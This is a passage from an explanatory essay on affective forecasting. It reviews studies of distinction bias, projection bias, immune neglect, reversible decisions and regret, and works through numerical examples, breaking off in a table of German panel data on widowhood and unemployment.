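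Participants in this study only imagined selling poems, so it compares two ways of imagining a result. Hsee and Zhang's next study used real experiences. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues later repeated two of the original experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. They found the same pattern with the imagined book sales, but the *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists the overall outcome as mixed. The effect is therefore well supported for imagined results but less certain when people experience the results of their choices.

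Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) studied predictions about a real outcome, student housing. Before a university randomly assigned undergraduates to halls of residence, the students predicted how happy they would be in halls they considered desirable or undesirable. They then rated their happiness over the following two years. According to Crawford and Marsh's summary, students in desirable halls were less happy than they had expected, and those in undesirable halls were less unhappy. Differences between the students in each hall cannot easily explain this result, because the university assigned the halls at random, but differences between residents might explain the results of the comparison of Californians with Midwesterners.

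According to an explanation reported by the Happier Lives Institute, a research organization, students focused on what differed most between the halls. The buildings varied a great deal and the social life much less, so students based their forecasts on the buildings, even though they said, when asked, that social life mattered more. Suppose social life counts for 80 per cent of a student's happiness and the building for 20 per cent. Social life is a 7 out of 10 in both halls, while the building is a 9 in one and a 3 in the other. Her happiness will be 7.4 in the first hall and 6.2 in the second, but if she ignores social life because it is the same in both, she will predict a 9 and a 3.

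Ignoring what two options have in common does not change which is better, but it may lead someone to pay far too much for the better one.

### Asking someone who has been there

All these errors come from imagining an outcome, so an obvious remedy is to ask someone who is experiencing it. Gilbert, Killingsworth and two colleagues tested this in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009). Women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and profile, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him. The second group predicted their own enjoyment more accurately. A second experiment, in which people predicted their reaction to another student's assessment of them, had a similar result. Both experiments were small, with 25 predictions in the first and 88 participants in the second.

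Both the participants and outside judges thought information about the event would produce better forecasts than another person's reaction to it. This is understandable, because a photograph and a profile help a woman imagine the date, while a stranger's score comes without reasons. She may also think her taste in men is unlike other women's. But students at the same university may differ less than they suppose in how they react to a five-minute date with the same man, and the stranger's score reflects things no profile contains, such as whether he listens.

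Studies of illness suggest that the method could correct larger errors. The Happier Lives Institute describes research by Walsh and Ayton (2009) in which healthy people rated their happiness at 6.3 out of 9 on average and people with chronic conditions such as diabetes or epilepsy rated theirs at 5.9. Healthy people had expected the patients to rate it at 3.9. Schkade and Kahneman found that students who knew a paraplegic thought paraplegics were in better moods than other students did. Among 119 students, those who had never known a paraplegic thought that paraplegics were in a bad mood 43 per cent of the time and in a good one 32 per cent. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative put the figures at 20 and 53 per cent. These estimates do not show which group was right, and friends may see people at their best, but the more positive estimate fits how Walsh and Ayton's patients rated themselves.

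Whether asking others beats imagining depends on how much people differ. Suppose forecasts about an illness are too low by d points on average, and that people's actual happiness with the illness varies around its mean with a standard deviation of s. Suppose also that a forecaster has no idea whether she would be happier or unhappier than the typical patient. Ignoring random errors in her forecast, the average squared error of each method is:

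| Method | Average squared error | Typical error if d = 2 and s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining the illness | d² + s² | 2.5 |
| Asking one patient chosen at random | 2s² | 2.1 |
| Using the average of many patients | s² | 1.5 |

Here d is the gap in Walsh and Ayton's figures, and s is roughly the spread of happiness among the football fans, who also used a nine-point scale. One patient is a better guide than imagination if s is smaller than d, and the average of many patients is better still. But a forecaster who knew exactly how she differed from the typical patient would have an average squared error of d², so her forecast would be more accurate than one based on the average of many patients if s were larger than d.

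In Moeck and colleagues' study of everyday life, participants made only small errors on average in predicting the next day's positive feelings and could tell fairly well how they would compare with other people. They would therefore have gained little by replacing their own forecasts with a stranger's report. Asking others should help most with unfamiliar events that people misjudge in the same direction, such as living with an illness, and least with matters of taste. For example, one person's experience of eating Kahneman and Snell's yogurt for a week would have been a poor guide to another's.

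The answers also depend on whom one asks and how. If Helen talks to her future colleagues, she will hear from people who stayed, and those who hated the job may have left. A colleague who rates his happiness at 8 out of 10 may have a cheerful temperament rather than a good job, so she might also ask how happy he was in his last one, though he may misremember. The Happier Lives Institute cites a study by Smith and colleagues in which kidney patients, looking back after a transplant, remembered their earlier quality of life as much lower than they had rated it at the time. Asking them how much the operation had helped would have produced an exaggerated answer. It would have been safer to ask how they felt now and compare their answers with those of patients still waiting for a kidney.

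Other people's reports can also correct how much someone expects to enjoy her options without helping her choose between them. If Ruth asks people who work in each of her three cities, she may learn to lower her expectations, but she should keep her own ranking where her tastes are unusual. Ines would do better to adopt other people's ranking, if she would turn out to like what most people like. Neither of them can tell before she moves whether to rely on her own ranking or other people's.

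## Projecting present feelings onto the future

Even if Helen imagines her whole life in the new city, including the commute and the laundry, she might misjudge it because of how she feels at the time. If she visits in January, when it is cold and gets dark by half past four, she may expect to dislike the city in June as well. She knows that June will be warmer and lighter, but she underestimates how differently she will feel about the city by then.

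Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how much, so they expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones too closely. They call this error projection bias. It concerns the state people are in when they imagine an event, unlike focalism, which concerns what they leave out.

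### The model

Loewenstein and colleagues treat tastes as depending on a "state", which can be hunger, a mood, a habit or anything else that changes how much a person enjoys something. If u(c, s) is the value of consuming c in state s, a person who is now in state s′ predicts it as

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − a) u(c, s) + a u(c, s′)

The prediction is a weighted average of the value in the future state and the value in the present one. The weight on the present value, a, ranges from 0 for someone who predicts correctly to 1 for someone who expects to feel exactly as they do now.

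Suppose a snack is worth 10 to a shopper when he is hungry and 2 when he is full, in the same units as its price, and let a, the weight he gives his present state, be 0.4. If he is hungry now but will eat the snack after dinner, when he is full, he predicts that it will be worth (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 10) = 5.2. He buys it for 4, expecting to gain 1.2, but loses 2. The same bias can also stop him from buying. If he is full now and is shopping for a time when he will be hungry, he predicts that the snack will be worth (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 2) = 6.8, so he turns it down at a price of 8, even though it would have been worth 10 to him.

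Neither mistake comes from impatience. An impatient shopper can predict correctly that the snack will be worth 2 after dinner, but he cares more about the present. He would pay at most 2 for it, and probably less, whereas the shopper with projection bias pays too much. An impatient person may also know he is impatient and take steps to restrain himself. Someone with projection bias can't see the error in his current forecast, or he would correct it. He may still know he tends to make such errors, which is why some people refuse to shop on an empty stomach.

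The formula is deliberately simple. It gives a person the same value of a for every kind of state, so someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine would predict their tastes under addiction as accurately as their tastes under thirst. It also assumes that people get the direction of change right. Noise is the one possible exception Loewenstein and colleagues know of. People seem to expect to get used to it, but tend to become more irritated instead.

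Experiments with coffee mugs give a rough estimate of a. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which people who had received a mug asked $6.37 for it on average, while people without one offered $1.85. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39, even though the researchers rewarded accurate guesses. Each guess lies between the true figure and the guessers' own price, and both correspond to an a of about 0.45. These people were predicting what strangers would do, but another study found a similar error in people's predictions about themselves. People who imagined owning a mug predicted a lower selling price than they asked for once they received it.

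### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested whether hunger affects people's choices for a later date. In Amsterdam, 200 employees of banks, insurance companies, a hospital, a university and shops chose a free snack, which the researchers promised to bring a week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, nuts and two kinds of chocolate bar. Half of the employees chose straight after lunch and half late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry. Each half was split again by whether the snack would arrive after lunch or late in the afternoon, which made four groups of 50. The table gives the percentage in each group who chose an unhealthy snack.

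| | Snack due when hungry | Snack due when full |
|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose when full | 56% | 26% |

People only partly took their future hunger into account. Among employees who would be in the same state a week later, 78 per cent of the hungry and 26 per cent of the full chose an unhealthy snack, which gives some idea of what people want in each state. If hungry employees choosing for a time just after lunch had fully allowed for being full then, about 26 per cent would have chosen an unhealthy snack, but 42 per cent did. Present hunger (p < 0.004) and future hunger (p < 0.001) both had statistically significant effects. Putting the percentages into the formula gives an a of about 0.3 for the hungry and 0.4 for the full. These estimates are very rough, because a percentage of people does not measure how much anyone values a snack. Two of the four percentages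 also differ by two points elsewhere in the article.

A week later, the researchers returned at the promised time and let everyone choose again. Far more people took an unhealthy snack. Judging by how many changed their minds, the share rose from 78 to 92 per cent among those who were hungry both times, and from 26 to 70 per cent among those who were full both times. Projection bias can't explain these changes, because people in these two groups could predict their later appetite from how hungry they already were.

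Read and van Leeuwen attribute the changes to the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure. In their example, the healthy snack brings 25 units of value at first and 200 later, while the unhealthy one brings 100 at first and 100 later. Someone who halves the value of everything after the present moment prefers the unhealthy snack if she can have it now (150 against 125), but the healthy one if she is choosing for next week (112.5 against 100). She changes her mind even though she has predicted both values correctly. For this reason, the researchers measured projection bias by comparing the advance choices with one another, not with what people finally took.

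Impatience might still have affected the advance choices. Neuroscience News' *Don't make major decisions on an empty stomach* reports a University of Dundee study in which people would normally wait 35 days for a reward to double, but only 3 days when they were hungry. If hunger makes people care less about the distant future, a hungry employee might care less about her health and order chocolate for next week, even if she knows she won't be hungry when it comes. But the hunger in such experiments can be severe. In one described in the Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry*, the hungry group fasted for 10 hours, much longer than the time between lunch and half past four.

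In one study, people addicted to heroin came to a clinic for buprenorphine, a drug that reduces craving, and chose between an extra dose and extra cash at a visit five days later. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, those who chose just before taking their dose for the day valued the extra dose almost twice as much as those who chose just after. The extra dose and the cash would arrive on the same day, so a preference for quicker rewards does not easily explain the difference.

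### Weather and large purchases

Hunger passes within hours, and a bad choice of snack matters little. Economists have used the weather to test whether the same error affects larger purchases, because it changes from day to day and shoppers can't control it. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied orders for cold-weather items. They estimated that if the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower, the probability of a return was 3.95 per cent higher relative to the existing rate. In a hypothetical case where 20 in every 100 items normally came back, about 20.8 would come back if ordered on a day that much colder.

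The effect is small, but returns are useful evidence because they show that customers changed their minds. A cold morning may remind people that their old coat has worn out, which would increase orders, but people who need a coat have no obvious reason to send it back. Returns probably undercount mistakes, since some customers who regret buying a coat will keep it to avoid the trouble of sending it back.

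In *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) analyzed more than 40 million vehicle transactions and found that whether people bought a convertible or a four-wheel drive depended strongly on the weather at the time. Buyers keep a car for years, so one warm week is a poor guide to the weather they will drive it in. Cars cost far more than coats, so the weather seems to influence choices even when the stakes are high.

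The weather could affect these purchases without making people mispredict their tastes. On a hot day, a shopper may think about how well an air conditioner cools a room and pay less attention to its running costs. In *Daily temperature and sales of energy-using durables*, Bonan, Cattaneo and colleagues (2024) note that earlier studies usually treat projection bias and attention as alternative explanations but cannot separate them in the data. They adopt a theory in which projection bias is one result of a wider tendency to give too much weight to whatever stands out.

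Their own study followed 112,428 users of an Italian online retailer from June to October 2018. People bought more air conditioners on hot days and fewer tumble dryers on hot, windy ones. The weather did not affect sales of appliances such as washing machines and dishwashers, so the results can't simply reflect people staying indoors and shopping more. The researchers also concluded that the data didn't fit explanations based on people bringing forward a planned purchase, replacing a broken machine or needing cooling urgently. They had no data on returns, though, so they couldn't tell whether people who bought on hot days were more likely to regret it.

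On hot days, people also searched less before buying an air conditioner and chose less efficient models. This seems to favour attention over projection bias as the explanation. Someone who expects future days to feel as hot as today should expect to use the air conditioner heavily, which is a reason to pay more for an efficient one. A buyer thinking only about cooling the room may overlook efficiency. But Bonan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by He and others, which found that uncomfortable temperatures made buyers more likely to choose efficient models. The evidence that temporary weather affects purchases of durable goods is therefore stronger than the evidence that projection bias is the reason.

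### Waiting before a decision

When someone buys a durable good, what should matter is how much they will value it on average while they own it. Let D be the number of days it will last, m̄ its average value per day and P its price. In the model of Loewenstein and colleagues, a buyer who values it at m today expects to gain

D[(1 − a)m̄ + am] − P

Suppose Tom would use an exercise bike 100 times before it wore out. A session is worth £2 to him on average, so the bike is worth £200, but it costs £260. On one day in ten, he is so keen on exercise that a session seems worth £4. If a, the weight he gives his present feelings, is 0.4, he then values the bike at 100 × (1.2 + 1.6) = £280 and buys it. On other days he is less keen and doesn't buy it.

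Having more time to decide can make this mistake more likely. If Tom can buy the bike on only one day, he has a 10 per cent chance of making the mistake. If he can buy it on any of ten days, and his mood on one day is unrelated to his mood on the next, the chance rises to 65 per cent. He can reverse a decision not to buy by coming back the next day, but he usually can't reverse a purchase, so feeling too keen on just one of those days is enough.

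Waiting helps if Tom has to want the bike on more than one day. If he had to confirm his order on a second day, when his mood was unrelated to his mood on the first, the chance of a mistaken purchase from a single order would fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Even if he could place an order on each of ten days and confirm each one separately, the chance of at least one mistaken purchase would be only about 10 per cent.

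Cooling-off laws have a similar effect, because they let customers cancel certain purchases within a few days. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that these laws may also discourage sales staff from stirring up enthusiasm that won't last. Health clubs can profit from such enthusiasm by selling memberships to people who have just decided to get fit. In data from three clubs in New England, members with monthly contracts paid an average of $17 per visit and those with yearly contracts $15, although they could have paid $10 per visit without a contract. The economists who collected the data thought that people had overestimated their self-control, but some may also have expected to stay as keen as when they signed up.

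The wait has to be long enough for the person's state to change. If Tom's enthusiasm lasts a fortnight, he will make the same mistake when asked again after three days. Some feelings change much faster. Among 168 cancer patients in hospital for end-of-life care, the will to live, measured on a 100-point scale, fluctuated by an average of 30 per cent over 12 hours and by more than 60 per cent over 30 days.

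The second day can also be misleading. A £180 bike would be worth buying, but on a day when a session seemed worth only £1, Tom would value the bike at £160 and cancel. He could order it again later, whereas Helen can't turn down a job and expect the firm to keep it open. She would do better to write down what she thinks of the offer on several days, some good and some bad, before she replies. In the model, forecasts that are too high on some days and too low on others average out to the correct value if the days are typical.

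Waiting before buying something may work better than having the right to return it. The mug experiments suggest that people don't foresee how attached they will become to something once they own it. They may buy it because they think they can easily send it back, and then find that they don't want to part with it. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that this reluctance makes money-back guarantees cheaper for shops to offer.

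Delaying a choice can also conflict with the usual remedy for impatience, which is to commit early. An employee in Amsterdam who wanted to eat fruit would have done better to choose a week ahead, after lunch, than to wait until the snacks were in front of her.

Some feelings arise only after a person has made a choice, so waiting before deciding won't let them experience those feelings in advance. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey of high-school students in which 15 per cent of occasional smokers thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42 per cent still were. These students couldn't know what a strong craving felt like until they had one, though some may have overestimated their self-control. Heavy smokers, who presumably knew the craving well, made closer predictions. Of these, 68 per cent expected to still be smoking, and 80 per cent still smoked at least half a pack a day.

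People write a living will in case they become too ill to decide on their treatment, so they have to predict what they will want. In one study, 10 per cent of healthy people said they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer, compared with 42 per cent of cancer patients. The patients may have differed from the healthy people in ways other than their illness. But if healthy people underestimate how much three more months would come to matter to them, their living wills may refuse treatment that they would later want.

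## Adaptation, self-justification and regret

Suppose Helen takes the job and her new manager turns out to be unfair. In the first week, she thinks about him on the bus, over dinner and while trying to sleep. Three months later, she thinks about him mainly when he is in the room. She has worked out that his own boss bullies him, which makes his behavior easier to bear. She tells her friends that she would never have learned to stand up for herself at her old firm. He is as unfair as ever, but she feels better about him and about having moved.

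Someone who doesn't foresee these changes will expect to be unhappier than she turns out to be. Wilson and Gilbert argue that making sense of an event speeds people's recovery from it, and that people don't realize how quickly they will do this. People do know that feelings fade. Crawford and Marsh describe a study of driving tests in which people expected their feelings about passing or failing to fade at a steady rate, but the feelings faded much faster.

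When people recall their own lives, the feelings attached to bad events have usually faded faster and further than those attached to good events. One diary study detected the difference within 12 hours. To test whether people expect this, Crawford and Marsh had participants read about good events, such as starting a relationship, and bad ones, such as a break-up, and estimate how strong the feelings would be after a week, a month and a year. Participants correctly expected bad events to lose more of their feeling in the long term, but wrongly expected good events to lose more in the short term.

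Bad feelings might fade simply because time passes. They might also fade because people do something, without noticing it, to make themselves feel better.

### Immune neglect

Gilbert and colleagues argued in 1998 that people ease their own unhappiness by excusing their failures and finding advantages in their losses. They called the many ways people do this the "psychological immune system". Immune neglect is the failure to foresee how much one will explain away or come to terms with a bad outcome. The researchers thought that these defenses work best when people don't notice them. A man may persuade himself that he never loved the wife who left him, but he will find that harder to believe if a friend reminds him of the poems he wrote her.

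A gloomy forecast is not enough to demonstrate immune neglect. Gilbert and colleagues listed five other possible causes. People may picture the wrong event, hold false beliefs about how such events feel, or forget everything else that will be going on. They may also imagine the initial shock and adjust too little for the passage of time, or exaggerate to brace or motivate themselves.

To separate immune neglect from these causes, the researchers staged two versions of unpleasant events, one easier to explain away than the other. People who merely exaggerate should still expect to feel better after the easier one, while people who overlook their own capacity to explain things away should expect to feel equally bad after both. The researchers also described the events in advance and measured feelings within minutes, so participants had little chance to picture the wrong event or be distracted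 by other events.

In the job-rejection study, 91 women at the University of Texas applied for a $25 job trying out products. Each read her answers to 15 questions into a microphone, supposedly for business students in the next room. In the unfair version, a single student could reject her, and the questions had little to do with the job. In the fair version, three students heard relevant answers and would reject her only if each independently judged her unsuitable. Every applicant then received a rejection letter. The table shows the change in happiness since arrival, on a 10-point scale, for the 39 women who made forecasts and whose data the researchers used.

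| | Fair decision | Unfair decision |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for just after the news | −2.11 | −2.10 |
| Feeling just after the news | −0.68 | −0.40 |
| Forecast for ten minutes later | −2.00 | −1.90 |
| Feeling ten minutes later | −1.26 | 0.00 |

The women expected the fairness of the decision to make almost no difference to how they felt. Ten minutes after the letter, those with an unfair judge were as happy as when they had arrived, while those with a fair one were 1.26 points less happy. Making a forecast does not seem to have caused this difference, because it also appeared among another 39 women who made no forecasts. After ten minutes, their happiness had fallen by 0.10 points if the decision had been unfair and by 0.84 if it had been fair.

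Immune neglect explains only part of the error. The women had expected to lose about two points of happiness as soon as they read the letter, but they lost about half a point. They may have begun making excuses at once, but they may also have cared less about a $25 job than they had imagined. The later difference arose partly because people recovered from the unfair decision and partly because those rejected by the fair panel became less happy. Between the two ratings, the forecasters with an unfair judge gained 0.40 points, while those with a fair panel lost another 0.58.

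Another of the experiments involved 73 students. About half were told that they had the dullest of three personality types, while the others only predicted how they would feel if told this. Some of the students who received the result heard that a computer program had classified them, and others heard that two experienced clinicians had agreed on it. Among students who thought well of themselves, those classified by the computer were happier five minutes later than those classified by the clinicians (5.31 against 3.80 out of 7). Forecasters who thought well of themselves did not expect to feel better if the result came from the computer. Their forecasts averaged 3.40 for the computer and 4.36 for the clinicians. They therefore overestimated their unhappiness only when the result was easy to dismiss, which a general tendency to exaggerate does not easily explain. However, two of these four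 averages came from only five people each. The source made no difference to students with a lower opinion of themselves, who were more likely to expect a dull result.

The remaining experiment used a newspaper story about a baby who suffocated in a playpen. In one version the babysitter had been careful, and in the other she had forgotten to check the lock. The researchers expected readers to find the death less frightening if they could blame someone. On a 9-point scale, readers' fear and worry rose by 1.34 points when the babysitter had been careful and by 0.12 when she had been careless. Forecasters, who had seen only summaries, expected rises of 2.42 and 2.21. But the stories also differed in other ways. In the version with the careless babysitter, the baby was already severely ill and had only two or three years to live, which may have made readers less upset regardless of blame.

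The same pattern appeared in all three experiments, but the statistical evidence in each is weak. To establish immune neglect, a study has to show that the ease of explaining an event away affects feelings more than it affects forecasts. The broadest test of this difference was not statistically significant in the job study (p = 0.18), the personality study (p = 0.07) or the newspaper study (p = 0.25). The researchers relied on narrower comparisons planned in advance, most of which matched their predictions.

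Gilbert and colleagues considered whether participants might have hidden their disappointment, but thought it unlikely because people who wanted to look brave would also have hidden it after a fair rejection or a clinician's verdict.

People may not learn how resilient they are from repeated setbacks because, Gilbert and colleagues suggest, they seldom make forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong and often misremember them later. Even those who notice an error may draw too narrow a lesson. Someone who enjoys a roller coaster she had dreaded, for example, may conclude that the ride was lower than it looked, rather than that she copes better than she thinks. People with claustrophobia learn to predict their fear more accurately within a few trials, but only when researchers have them state a prediction and then test it straight away.

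### Choices that people can reverse

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, argued that being able to reverse a choice can make people less satisfied with it. For example, most people would welcome a trial month in a new job with their old job held open, but that option could leave them less satisfied with the new job. When people dislike an outcome, they first try to change it, and they start to see it more favorably only when they can't. People who overlook this will also miss the advantage of making a final choice.

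The researchers offered a photography course to 64 Harvard students. Each student took 12 photographs of things that mattered to them at the university and printed two in a darkroom. An experimenter then asked them to keep one print and give up the other. Some students could swap the prints during the next few days. The experimenter told the others that their choice was final because the print they gave up would go to England straight away.

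Some students predicted how strongly they would prefer, four days later, the print they had kept. They expected the option of swapping to make no difference. Other students kept their print and reported their preference after about three days. Those who couldn't swap had shifted further in favour of their print since rating the prints before choosing than those who could (p = 0.03). Preferences had hardly changed about a week later, when nobody could swap any more. The students who'd had the option were just as content with the arrangement as those who hadn't, so they don't seem to have noticed its effect.

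The students knew before choosing whether they could change their minds, so those with a final choice may just have chosen more carefully. A second experiment, with 60 students, ruled this out. The students ranked nine art posters and chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. After they had chosen, the experimenter told them whether they could exchange their poster during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, students with a final choice ranked their poster higher than before, while those who could exchange it did not. Forecasters again expected no change in either case. The difference between the two conditions was only just significant (p = 0.05), and 22 of the 60 students had chosen the poster they ranked lower, which means many had no strong initial preference. In a third experiment, most people preferred the version of the poster study in which they could change their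 minds.

Later work supports Gilbert and Ebert's explanation. According to *Keeping one's options open* (2011), thoughts related to a decision come to mind more readily while people can still change it. In the *Reversible decisions* experiments, people who had made a final choice more readily thought of the good points of what they had chosen and the bad points of what they had rejected. After a reversible choice, they tended to do the opposite. Both articles concern what people think about after choosing, so they test the explanation more than they repeat the photograph study. A review, *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility An Empirical Overview* (2016), calls the evidence for lower satisfaction and greater regret unequivocal, which is too strong for the two original experiments because they were small.

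These results also leave out much of what makes an option valuable. Only one student in the photograph study swapped prints, and the researchers removed her from the analysis. They therefore measured how the option harmed people who didn't use it, but not how it benefited someone who did. People also learn little from a few more days with a photograph. In a trial month, Helen would learn whether her manager was unfair, which she couldn't find out beforehand, and Gilbert and Ebert accept that buyers learn a great deal from a few days with a car. Leiden Psychology Blog's *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy*, by a researcher who worked on reversible decisions, mentions temporary contracts and couples who live together before they marry. People learn something during both kinds of trial, and they may gain more by avoiding a bad job or marriage than they lose in contentment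 with a good one.

People who abandon their first choice seem to regret switching even when the new choice turns out well, according to Science Norway. Kirkebøen, a researcher interviewed there, suggests that they think more about what they gave up than about what they gained, and that they have probably compared more alternatives. They were also often less sure from the start, which may contribute to the regret.

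### Remembering a choice

Choice-supportive memory is the tendency to recall mainly the good points of what one chose, which makes the choice look better in retrospect than it did at the time. *Reversible decisions* found that people think more easily of the facts that favour a final choice, which suggests how this tendency could begin. But people can think of these facts more easily without misremembering anything. Helen may recall her job's good salary before its long commute and still know that she had considered both.

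To show that memory has changed, researchers have to compare what people recall thinking with what they said at the time. Crawford and Marsh cite a study of how people remembered their earlier opinions of their romantic relationships. Those who saw themselves as stable over time remembered their opinions as closer to their present feelings than they had actually been. This distortion would make a choice of partner look better only while the person was happy with it, because they would remember having been sure all along. If they became unhappy, they would remember having had doubts, which would make the choice look worse.

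### Regret

People can be unhappy about an outcome without regretting their choice. They feel regret mostly when they think they should have acted differently, so people who are good at avoiding self-blame should also be good at avoiding regret. A 2004 article, *Looking forward to looking backward*, reports four studies of whether people foresee this.

The studies compared near misses with clear ones. Suppose Tom stops for coffee on his way to the station. If he misses the train by ten seconds, he can easily imagine having caught it, so he expects to blame himself for stopping. If he misses it by ten minutes, he expects to mind less, because skipping the coffee would not have helped. Students in a contest overestimated how much more regret they would feel after nearly winning than after clearly losing. Subway passengers made the same mistake about narrowly missing a train. Those who had actually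 missed one narrowly reported no more regret than those who had missed it by a wide margin. After missing his train, Tom may blame a slow ticket barrier rather than himself.

These results concern the extra regret that people expect from a near miss, and missing a train matters little. *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* describes a test with more at stake. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Regrettably, Humans Mispredict Their Emotions After Decision Making*, pairs of people negotiated for money, and participants who had made reasonably high offers but unexpectedly failed felt less regret than they had predicted. They may have found it easy to excuse themselves because they had offered a fair amount. In a second study, students who got better marks than they had expected overestimated how much they would rejoice. They also felt slightly more regret than they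 had predicted, although this difference was marginal. People therefore do not overestimate regret in every situation.

Someone who expects too much regret may avoid risks that are worth taking. Suppose a person is offered a bet with an even chance of winning £6 or losing £4. The bet is worth £1 on average, but she turns it down because she expects the loss to hurt more than the win would please her. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, in *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error*, argue that such expectations are often wrong. Participants in their studies misjudged how much they would rationalize a loss and overestimated how much they would dwell on it. If the loss would feel no worse than the win would feel good, she is giving up money without making herself any happier on average.

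Regret about not doing something can last much longer. Gilbert and colleagues accept that people sometimes underestimate how long they will feel bad. They cite Gilovich and Medvec (1995) for the example of someone who turns down a job or a marriage proposal and regrets it for years. That research is best known for a pattern in which people regret their actions more at first but their failures to act more in the long run.

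This is difficult to reconcile with a simple reading of the photograph study. On that reading, if Helen turns down the job, she should soon become content with her decision because she can't reverse it. She might not, possibly because she never finds out what the job would have been like. If she takes it and it goes badly, she will know what went wrong, and she can explain it, make the best of it or leave. If she refuses it, the job she imagines may stay as attractive as it was on the day of the offer. She would then have no particular disappointment to come to terms with, and would still be comparing her life with a better one she might have had.

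### Exaggeration as motivation

People may benefit from expecting outcomes to matter more than they will. Gilbert and colleagues described a student who tells herself that failing tomorrow's algebra test will ruin her life, and so skips a party to revise. They also suggested that planning excuses in advance could be self-defeating. An applicant who tells herself that such jobs are easy to find may care less about getting this one. Morewedge and Buechel (2013) developed the argument that exaggerated forecasts can motivate people to work for the results they want.

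Whether this makes the exaggeration useful depends on how hard the student would otherwise work. Suppose failing would lower her happiness by 20 units, an evening of revision lowers it by 1, and each further evening reduces her chance of failing by less than the one before. The value of an evening is the reduction in that chance multiplied by the happiness she would lose by failing.

| Evening | Fall in chance of failing | True value | Value if she expects failing to cost 40 |
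|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 points | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Second | 8 points | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Third | 4 points | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Fourth | 2 points | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The student should revise for two evenings, because a third would take away more happiness than it would add. If she expects failing to feel twice as bad as it would, she revises for three and is slightly worse off. But suppose she is also impatient and gives future feelings only half their proper weight. With an accurate forecast, she would stop after one evening. With the exaggerated forecast, the two errors cancel out and she revises for two, as she should. This calculation leaves out any anxiety the forecast causes her and any harm from failing other than lost happiness.

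The motivational account can't explain all of the evidence, because people also exaggerate their future feelings when they can't affect the result. The women in the job study made their forecasts after they had finished reading out their answers, the Texan voters had already cast their ballots, and the students waiting for a hall of residence could not influence a random draw. People might exaggerate from habit in such cases, having found it useful in others. But if exaggerating serves to motivate people, they should do it more when they can still affect the result than when they can't. A study could test this by varying only whether effort makes a difference.

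Exaggerated fears can also stop people from doing something that would help them. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, cite research in which people were less likely to ask for genetic test results if they expected the results to distress them. They also cite a study in which women at high risk of breast cancer were more likely to refuse preventive medication if they expected greater stress. When people expect to feel very bad, they are drawn to whatever seems likely to spare them the feeling, which may be avoidance rather than effort.

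Liu and colleagues' own experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Chinese students proposed a division of 100 yuan, about $15, to a student in another room. The other student did not exist, and the experimenters decided at random whether to report that the offer had been accepted. In the first experiment, the 84 participants forecast their feelings about both outcomes half an hour before making their offers. In the second, 192 participants played two rounds. All ratings ran from 1 to 9.

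| | Forecast | Feeling reported |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness after acceptance, first experiment | 7.05 | 6.35 |
| Happiness after acceptance, second experiment | 6.94 | 6.34 |
| Unhappiness after rejection, first experiment | 6.29 | 5.78 |
| Unhappiness after rejection, second experiment | 6.01 | 5.52 |

People overestimated both feelings by 0.5 to 0.7 points, and the errors were no larger for the bad outcome. Immune neglect should affect only the bad outcome, so something else must have contributed, at least to the forecasts of happiness.

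The second experiment also related these errors to what people offered in the next round. The more people had overestimated their happiness after an acceptance, the less generous their next offer was. The more they had overestimated their unhappiness after a rejection, the more generous it was. Liu and colleagues conclude that people might do better to be more cautious about good outcomes and more optimistic about bad ones. But they calculated each error by subtracting the reported feeling from the forecast, so the forecast may have had little to do with the later offers. People who were less happy after an acceptance may have felt less generous, whatever they had predicted. The results also do not show whether exaggerated forecasts help or harm the person making the offer, since a more generous offer leaves that person with less money but is more likely to be accepted.

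## How people judge major decisions afterwards

Most of the experiments on self-justification concerned small events, such as losing a $25 job or giving up a photograph. Researchers can't arrange for people to lose a husband or fall ill, so they study weightier events by following people whose lives have changed anyway. Some studies recorded what people expected and compared it with how they later felt, while others only asked people afterwards how satisfied they were. If Helen says five years after her move that she is glad she went, she may have expected to be glad or may have dreaded going. Without a record of what she expected, nobody can tell whether her forecast was wrong.

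### Five years after a life event

From 1991 to 2004, participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly survey in Germany, rated their life satisfaction and predicted how they would feel in five years, both on a scale from 0 to 10. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2019) compares the forecasts people made in their first interview after a major event with their satisfaction five years later.

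The raw averages are misleading. People who had just lost a husband or wife predicted an average satisfaction of 5.80, and five years later the average was 6.84. But many of them were old, and older people tend to be too pessimistic about their future satisfaction whatever has happened to them. Odermatt and Stutzer therefore compared each person's forecasts and later reports with that person's usual answers from more than three years before the event, and adjusted for age, year and region. The table gives the resulting changes, rounded to two decimal places.

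| Event | Change at first interview | Change forecast for five years later | Actual change five years later | Forecast minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
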